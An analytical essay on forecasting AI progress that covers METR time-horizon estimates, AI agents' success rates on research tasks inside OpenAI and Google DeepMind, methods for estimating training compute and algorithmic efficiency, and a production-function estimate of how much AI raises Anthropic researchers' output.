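Before METR published a result for Mythos Preview, people tried to infer its time horizon from Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. One estimate was 87 hours, which is more than two working weeks and over five times the 16 hours METR later reported.

Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.7 points a year while horizons doubled roughly every three months, so each doubling corresponded to 3.9 points. If the trend breaks at Opus 4.6, the index rises by 67.4 points a year afterwards. At that rate, it rises 11.2 points in the two months between the two systems' releases, which is equivalent to 2.86 doublings. Multiplying the 12-hour horizon by 2^2.86 gives an estimate of 87 hours.

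Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, also started from capability scores and predicted 16 hours, a month before METR's measurement appeared. Donahue fitted a line to the scores and horizons of 14 recent systems and read off the value for Mythos Preview. Both calculations assume that each extra point of capability multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. They can't differ because of that assumption, then, and the size of the assumed step in capability accounts for most of the gap:

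| Step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Points per doubling | Doublings | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 points (trend breaks at Opus 4.6) | 3.9 | 2.86 | 87 hours |
| 8 points (read off Anthropic's plot) | 3.9 | 2.0 | 49 hours |
| 8 points (read off Anthropic's plot) | 5 (Epoch AI's rule of thumb) | 1.6 | 36 hours |
| 4.8 points (trend breaks at Opus 4.5) | 3.9 | 1.2 | 28 hours |

Moving the break back by one system cuts the estimate from 87 hours to 28. The steeper slope is also less reliable, because it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself. Using that slope to estimate Mythos Preview's horizon treats one unusually large jump as a rate of growth, then converts it to hours using a ratio from a period of steadier growth.

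The result also depends on the starting value, because the calculation multiplies METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. The low end of METR's interval, 5 hours, would have given 36 hours, and the high end, 66 hours, would have given about 480. A line fitted through 14 systems is much less affected by an error in any one of them.

METR's measurement can't rule out the 87-hour figure for Mythos Preview because its task set contained no tasks that long, but later evidence makes the figure look unlikely. Starting from 16 hours in April and doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would reach about 45 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This is close to METR's figure for that system, about a working week. If Mythos Preview had reached 87 hours in April, horizons would have had to halve by September.

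### The tasks and the people

All this concerns how well METR measures performance on its own tasks. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI systems are about to replace skilled workers, because of the tasks METR chose and the people it timed.

Kwa and colleagues themselves listed ways the tasks differ from real work. A program can grade every task, and none involves other people or other AI agents. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI system changes it. They also rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No system they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. That is a fair point about publicity, but the result is out of date as a measure of current ability because the systems tested are from early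 2025 or before.

Witkin also objects that AI systems may have seen the answers. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original test, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. METR has since checked the effect of removing the roughly 15% of tasks it counts as public. The 50% horizon moved by no more than 10% in either direction for most systems, with Opus 4.6 the exception. This suggests memorised answers did not create the trend. But METR counts fewer tasks as public than Witkin does, so its check may have left in some of the tasks that worry him.

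The human times come from a small group. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and 286 successful attempts covered 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slowness. But METR added bonuses for finishing quickly, including one for the fastest person on each task, so it isn't clear whether the incentives made people slower or faster overall.

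Errors in the human times distort the doubling time only if they vary with task length. They could vary this way because METR averages only successful attempts. On the hardest tasks, the people who would have needed longest may have given up, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Most of METR's warnings concern what the hours mean. The people it times are new to each task, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI system can do an experienced employee's day of work. METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it contains a lot of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields,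 but with very different horizon lengths.

Automatic marking also overstates AI systems' abilities. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers reviewed code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. They would have rejected about half. An agent that passes 80% of such tests might therefore produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time, at least without further feedback.

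### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Until September 2026, outsiders had almost no figures on how often AI systems succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) then reported success rates for its own researchers' requests between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It counted a task as a success even if a researcher had stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

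OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The September figures measure something different, so the two sets don't form one series.

METR's curve offers a rough way to turn the November rates into horizons. If the typical task in each group is 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), two success rates are just enough to determine *h* and β:

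| | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve of this kind always fits two points perfectly, so the table can't show whether it is the right curve. The 80% readings are especially unreliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups.

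Even so, the results are well short of a working week. They can still be consistent with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system may complete some tasks that would take a person several days and still fail, unaided, at half of those that would take two hours.

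The kind of work explains some of this. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve AI to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Watching a training run may take a person hours without being difficult, in which case human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

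Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon release. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a rate of growth.

### How large the gap is

Naam uses the companies' charts to derive 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam then estimates the horizons comparable systems would have on METR's test, using the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling. The estimates are roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, or 41 times Google's.

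Naam's 16 minutes already include an allowance in the AI systems' favour. Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. The calculation in the table above made no such allowance, so it is partly luck that it also gave 16 minutes. If a tenth of the October tasks had been impossible for anyone, the 80% horizon in the table would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If a fifth had been impossible, it would rise to 44. Corrections of this size narrow the gap considerably, but a large gap remains.

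Some of the gap comes from Naam's own extrapolation, because the nine-hour and six-hour figures are converted from an index, much like the 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The latest 80% horizon that Naam takes from METR's chart is a measured four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, but this comparison understates the gap because Mythos Preview is older than some of the systems in the companies' data.

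A larger part of the gaps may arise because METR times outsiders, while an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers' speed, correcting for this would shrink the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, a modest disagreement by the standards of this field. However, OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of the correction applies.

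The rest of the gap could easily arise because real work is messier than METR's tasks and its results are judged more strictly. METR expected its test to overstate performance on real work for both reasons. So Naam is right that nobody should read a 40-hour horizon as 40 hours of an OpenAI researcher's work, but the 33-fold gap is not evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

For a forecast, it matters even more whether the gap is growing. A constant thirty-three-fold gap would only delay the forecast date by about five doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. If the gap comes mainly from whose time is used as the yardstick, there is some reason to expect it to stay roughly constant. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which calculates horizons on a different set of machine-learning tasks, compares its yardstick (a median AI researcher working without AI) with METR's contractors.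 It suggests that the choice of yardstick changes the level of the horizons more than their doubling time, but it has no ground truth to test its figures against.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The rough fit above also shows slow growth in the 80% horizon, which rises by only 30% in seven months. At METR's latest pace it would have almost quadrupled. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold over the same months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's current rate but faster than its original rate of one doubling every seven months. Success on the longer tasks improved so much that the fitted curve became flatter, which limited the rise in the 80% horizon.

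Neither growth rate is safe to extrapolate, because the tasks may have changed. METR gives every AI system the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of them, the success rate would rise without any gain in ability. Giving agents harder jobs as they improve would hold the rate down. OpenAI could separate these effects from real progress by running each new system on a fixed sample of its researchers' requests.

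## Estimating training compute and algorithmic efficiency from partial data

Benchmark scores and time horizons track what AI systems can do. Forecasters also need to know how much of the past improvement came from more computing power and how much from better methods, because the two may not keep growing at the same pace. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could publish this number, but many don't, so outsiders have to estimate it. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to estimate because even developers can't measure it directly. Forecasters treat it as the progress that remains after accounting for compute, so errors in their compute estimates also cause errors in their efficiency estimates.

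### Counting operations or chips

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One starts from the size of the AI system and the amount of training data. In a summary of the work, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues write it as

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

For a language system, the connections are roughly its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words). The factor of 2 is there because processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much calculation as processing the token, so the total is about three times as much, which gives the factor of 3. If the developer uses the data only once, the formula shortens to 6 × parameters × tokens.

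Suppose a developer trains a system with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This result is only as accurate as the two inputs, and a developer that keeps its compute secret usually keeps those secret too. Some systems, called *mixture of experts* models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so counting all their parameters would overstate their compute.

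The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language systems, although they are unsure of the best figure. If the invented system above trained at 30% utilisation on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would need 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days, to reach the same 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

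Outsiders rarely know all four inputs. For one large OpenAI training run at a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated the number of Nvidia H100 chips at 40,000 to 100,000, partly from satellite images, and the duration at 90 to 165 days (both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile). An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, so taking the middle of both ranges and 30% utilisation gives about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If utilisation could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%, and the errors in chip count, duration and utilisation are independent, this estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two. That error range is reasonable for a run whose data centre outsiders can identify, but other undisclosed runs are harder to estimate.

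### Inferring compute from spending or performance

Spending is a cruder guide to training compute. Epoch AI assumes that an hour on an H100 costs between $1.50 and $3, so $400 million would buy between 133 million and 267 million chip-hours. The larger problem is that companies report total spending, while forecasters want the compute behind one system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments.

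Growth in spending also understates growth in compute, because computing keeps getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If cost-effectiveness keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, Anthropic's compute is growing about sixfold a year, but outsiders can't tell how much of it goes into training rather than serving customers.

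Performance can stand in for compute when there is nothing else to go on. Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of the Epoch index, relate the two by

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe, meaning the methods and data together. A forecaster can estimate compute from a capability score by solving the equation for compute. With the paper's central values, a forecaster who assumed a recipe one year out of date would overestimate the compute sixfold. The estimate cannot also be used to measure algorithmic efficiency, because the forecaster had to assume a level of efficiency to produce it.

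### Efficiency as what is left over

Since effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency, the yearly growth factors multiply in the same way, so

growth in efficiency = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in training compute

Growth in algorithmic efficiency can be estimated as the growth in effective compute that growth in training compute can't explain. Economists estimate productivity the same way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. Suppose capability has risen as if effective compute were growing 15-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency must have grown threefold. Halving the estimate of compute growth to 2.5-fold doubles the estimate of efficiency growth to sixfold.

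Errors in compute estimates distort the estimated growth rate only if their proportional size changes over time. If every estimate were half the true figure, the growth rate would be unaffected. But the error may be growing, because developers now put much more compute into *post-training*, the stage in which a system learns to reason and follow instructions after its initial training on text, and they publish little about it. Suppose outside estimates captured all the compute used for systems in 2023 but only a quarter of it in 2025. They would understate compute growth by a factor of two a year, and an apparent sixfold annual gain in efficiency would really be threefold. Cunningham and colleagues single out compute figures since 2024 as uncertain, and include better ones in their list of data that companies should publish.

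To work out how fast effective compute is growing, forecasters also need a rate for converting capability into compute. Ho and colleagues estimated this rate from three generations of Meta's Llama systems, with four systems in each. Systems of one generation share a training recipe, so differences in their scores should come from compute alone. On average, tenfold more compute added about 0.39 units of capability. The most capable systems overall were improving by 0.30 units a year more than their growing compute could explain. At the Llama rate, a gain of 0.30 units would take about six times as much compute, so Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year.

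The conversion rate makes this figure very uncertain. The estimated gain is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone. The second estimate is higher because extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, which left more of the progress unexplained by compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. When they followed the systems with the best recipes instead of the highest scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

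### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and large systems, so they assumed that it does. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report experiments suggesting that the proportion changes with size. They trained small language systems using the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy.

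Most of the other changes they tested, such as better ways to encode the position of a word, gave small gains that were about the same at every scale. Multiplying the separate gains also exaggerated the total. In small systems, the product was 21.7-fold, but all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold saving.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to the compute budgets of notable 2023 systems. At those budgets, efficiency had improved about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text improved it another 3.7-fold. At very small budgets, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

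If this is right, an invention from 2017 can keep raising measured efficiency for years because developers keep training larger systems. The measured rate then depends on the baseline. Modern mixture-of-experts systems gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs of the size typical for the period, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold, a growth rate of zero.

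The study's weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 budgets are about a hundred thousand times larger, so a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the totals a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to historical systems instead of running experiments, and found that changes in how systems scale had contributed almost nothing. But later systems are usually also larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of newer methods from the effect of scale in historical data. Experiments can vary the two independently, so the study's small experiments are still the better evidence that scale matters, though not of how much.

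### Better methods or better data

Neither view fully explains the fastest estimates. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho also notes that AI systems improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and scale-dependent gains can't explain that improvement.

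Training data may explain much of the gap. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), noting that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as Millidge could tell, from AI developers. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3. Nobody tests for such information, so when developers choose data that teaches more useful skills, the scores show the improvement but not any knowledge lost.

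One way to improve the data is *distillation*, in which a small system learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's essay cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a system called BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation lets other developers reach an existing level of ability with less compute. It does much less to help the leading developer reach a new one, since there is no better system to learn from.

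### Falling prices as a proxy

Prices are public even when training compute is not. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

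How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends on which scores one follows, and for how long. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths but 7- to 10-fold for games. The price of a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and has little to do with technology.

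Cheaper hardware explains another part of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves a factor of 8 to 9 for better software, thinner margins and any subsidy from investors. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of software. It looked only at open systems, which competing companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

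Even a price corrected in this way reflects how efficiently a system runs, which can improve without any gain in training efficiency. Under the formula above, halving a system's parameters and doubling its training text leaves training compute unchanged. It also cuts the cost of running the system by about half, because each token passes through half as many parameters. A developer that expects many users will choose the smaller system, and prices will fall faster than training efficiency improves.

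### Which disagreements are real

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that algorithmic efficiency improves 16- to 60-fold a year, counting only systems that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any before them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), a forecasting model by Thomas Kwa, assumes a fivefold yearly gain, which Kwa describes as an educated guess.

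| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Training compute for equal text prediction, compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | Training compute for equal text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3-fold (2 to 6 not excluded) | Training compute for equal performance |
| METR | 5-fold | Assumed for both training and running |
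| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Training compute for equal capability across many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Personal judgement, including post-training |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | Price of running a system to a given score |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Least training compute yet used to reach a given capability |

Much of the spread comes from the estimates measuring different things. Roodman and Bye's figure is about running costs, so it can't contradict an estimate of training efficiency. MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that already exists, and the leading developers' progress could be much slower. MIRI's figure is also sensitive to which systems are compared. In a similar comparison, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute, a rate that would produce a 244-million-fold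 gain if it continued for a year.

Estimates also depend on how performance is measured. Those based on benchmarks include all the gains from teaching a system to solve maths problems, even gains from training aimed at the tests, while those based on text prediction leave them out. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, lower than most of the figures in the table, as expected for a measure that excludes post-training.

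Similar estimates can also rest on different definitions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply efficiency doubles every six to eight months. One covers initial training up to 2023, one is a guess about 2025 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and one is the corrected price trend in *The Price of Progress*. Because they measure different things, their closeness is only weak evidence that any of them is right.

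Once the definitions match, most central estimates for training lie between 2- and 10-fold, and their ranges overlap too much to tell which is most accurate. The higher figures are also not independent, since Ho led the six-fold study and wrote the essay behind the ten-fold judgement. The substantive dispute is whether efficiency would keep improving if training runs stopped getting larger.

Differences in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress compound over time. Over four years, a twofold yearly gain in efficiency becomes 16-fold, and a sixfold yearly gain becomes 1,296-fold. This 81-fold difference equals almost three years of growth in training compute at fivefold a year.

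While training compute is still growing quickly, uncertainty about the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency has a modest effect on a forecast date. Suppose that a milestone needs a thousand times today's effective compute and that training compute grows fivefold a year. The milestone is three years away if efficiency doubles each year and two years away if it grows sixfold. If training compute stopped growing, it would take ten years at the slower rate and just under four at the faster one.

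This is also why two forecasting models can agree for now and diverge later. Kwa combines a fivefold gain in efficiency with 2.6-fold growth in compute, for a total of 13-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report*'s central figures are threefold for efficiency and fivefold for compute, for a total of 15-fold. These totals are close, but if compute stopped growing and efficiency kept its pace, a thousandfold gain would take 4.3 years at Kwa's rate and 6.3 years at the report's. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, both would take longer, because much of the gain in efficiency would stop along with the growth in compute.

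## Using one observed number to narrow a family of models

Forecasters can disagree about an unmeasured quantity and still get similar answers, as with the two totals for growth in effective compute. How the total divides into parts doesn't matter to someone who needs only the total.

Often a family of models fits all the evidence so far, and its members differ in one parameter that nobody has measured. A new observation can help by contradicting some of these models, which narrows the parameter's possible range. It can also help if the models that fit it all give nearly the same answer to the forecaster's question, because the parameter's value then hardly matters.

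In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), Kwa uses one observation in both ways to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output. An uplift of 3 means AI is as useful as making every researcher three times as fast at everything.

The observed number comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers each merged 8 times as many lines of code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025, and Fortune (2026) gives it as the period before 2025. The difference matters little, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. If the baseline did include 2025, when output began to climb, the rise over the flat period would be more than eightfold.

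### From code to useful output

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also plan, read, interpret results and talk to each other. Economists handle this kind of problem with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = code^*w* × other work^(1 − *w*)

Here *w* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Both inputs are measured relative to their old levels, so output starts at 1. Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with the other work, which therefore stays at 1. If code output rises by a factor *M*, the uplift *U* is

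*U* = *M*^*w*

With half of working time spent on code, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This function has a built-in assumption about how well code can replace other work. A researcher who can produce code quickly might test 50 versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Or extra code might be useless until someone has decided what to do with it. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily code can replace other work in a given job. If coding becomes 1% faster relative to other work, a researcher who divides time sensibly will raise the ratio of code to other work by σ%. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values they are nearly interchangeable. The Cobb-Douglas function has σ = 1.

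The general version is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

output = [*w* × code^ρ + (1 − *w*) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Suppose that AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, and that researchers then divide their time again so as to get the most output. Kwa derives two equations:

*U* = [*w* × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *w*)]^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

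Neither *g* nor σ is public, but *M* is, so for any assumed σ the equations give both *g* and *U*. If σ = 2 and *w* = 0.5, the first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1) / 2 and the second becomes 8 = *g*² / *U*. Together they give *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so *g* is 4.83 and *U* is 2.91. Researchers would then spend 83% of their time on coding, up from 50%. That is 1.66 times as many hours, each 4.83 times as productive, which accounts for the eightfold rise.

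Kwa repeats this for a range of elasticities:

| σ | Researcher uplift | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | about 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the hourly speed-up varies almost fivefold, but the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83.

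### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Two effects almost cancel. If σ is high, researchers have shifted time into coding, so a smaller hourly speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. That lowers the uplift. But a high σ also means that extra code can take the place of other work, which makes it more valuable and raises the uplift. Near σ = 1, each unit of σ changes the natural logarithm of *U* by about

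*w*(1 − *w*) × [−ln *M* + (ln *M*)² / 2]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the smaller speed-up and the second from the greater value of code. They cancel exactly when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. At *M* = 8 and *w* = 0.5, the whole expression is 0.02, so changing σ by one unit changes the uplift by only about 2%.

If Anthropic had instead reported that each hour of coding was eight times as productive, that number would have been much less useful, because the same equations would give an uplift of 2.18 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Total code output is more informative because it also reflects how researchers responded to the faster tools, which depends on σ.

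### Which elasticities the observation excludes

The eightfold rise in code output rules out σ = 0, the case where code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their time on it could at most double their other work, so they would have no use for more than double the code.

Values of σ slightly above 0 are possible but strange. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to believe that the true speed-up is below 23 times and the share of time above 17%, which puts σ at 0.5 or more. Arithmetic rules out σ = 0, but the cut-off at 0.5 depends on a judgement about what is plausible.

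Both exclusions assume that researchers write only code that is worth their time. If three quarters of the new code were pointless, the useful part would only have doubled, and σ = 0 would be possible again. Anthropic also reports that people now produce code so fast that human review has become a bottleneck, which is some direct evidence that code and other work are complements. That suggests σ is below 1, but with an eightfold increase in code, this would hardly change the estimated uplift.

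### Where the estimate stops being robust

The cancellation works only near an eightfold increase. Solving the equations for other increases, still with half of working time spent on code, gives the following:

| Increase in code | Change in ln *U* per unit of σ, near σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | −0.12 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 8-fold | +0.02 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
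| 20-fold | +0.37 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.96 |

At a 20-fold increase, the highest uplift is 77% above the lowest, compared with 6% at an eightfold increase. Anthropic's figure rose from 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, so it has been moving quickly through the range where the uplifts are close together. Kwa extrapolates the trend to more than 10 by the end of June. Repeating the method with newer data will therefore give a less certain answer each time, unless other evidence narrows the range of σ.

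The share of time spent on code matters far more, even at an eightfold increase:

| Share of time on code before AI | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 70% | 4.31 | 4.29 | 4.50 |

Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of the values people call reasonable, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, any share below one third gives an uplift below 2. The conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 therefore depends on the share, which the eightfold figure does not narrow. Asking researchers how they spent their time in 2024 would improve the estimate more than any further work on σ.

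### What a count of lines leaves out

The analysis so far has weighted every line of code equally. Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

AI probably speeds up some code much more than the rest. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work that can't easily replace each other. The model assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, an eightfold rise in total lines means that low-stakes code became 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times, which gives an uplift of 2.49. Varying the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% gives a range of 2.33 to 2.66. That entire range is below the earlier one of 2.75 to 2.91,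 so this one change to the equations affects the uplift more than varying σ between 0.5 and 2.

AI systems may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers completed some tasks with AI and others without. Their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Dividing by a central value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. The simplest model then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the model with uneven speed-ups gives 1.84 to 2.08. The correction also moves *M* away from the point where σ cancels out, so the uplift estimate again depends somewhat on σ, falling from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 2.0 at σ = 2.

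Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer systems don't seem much wordier, so most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times should be real. Even if wordiness explained the entire first 2.5-fold rise, the remaining 3.2-fold rise would imply an uplift of 1.8.

That argument doesn't cover code that works but adds little. Staff at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that maps the dependencies between the tasks in a project. If half of Anthropic's code were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, eight units would be worth 4.4, and the simplest model would give an uplift of 2.1. If three quarters were like that, the model would give 1.6. Kwa suggests a lower limit on the value of such code. If AI makes it 25 times as fast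 to write, and a sensible person still chooses to spend an hour generating it rather than writing core code by hand, it must be worth at least one twenty-fifth as much per unit as core code.

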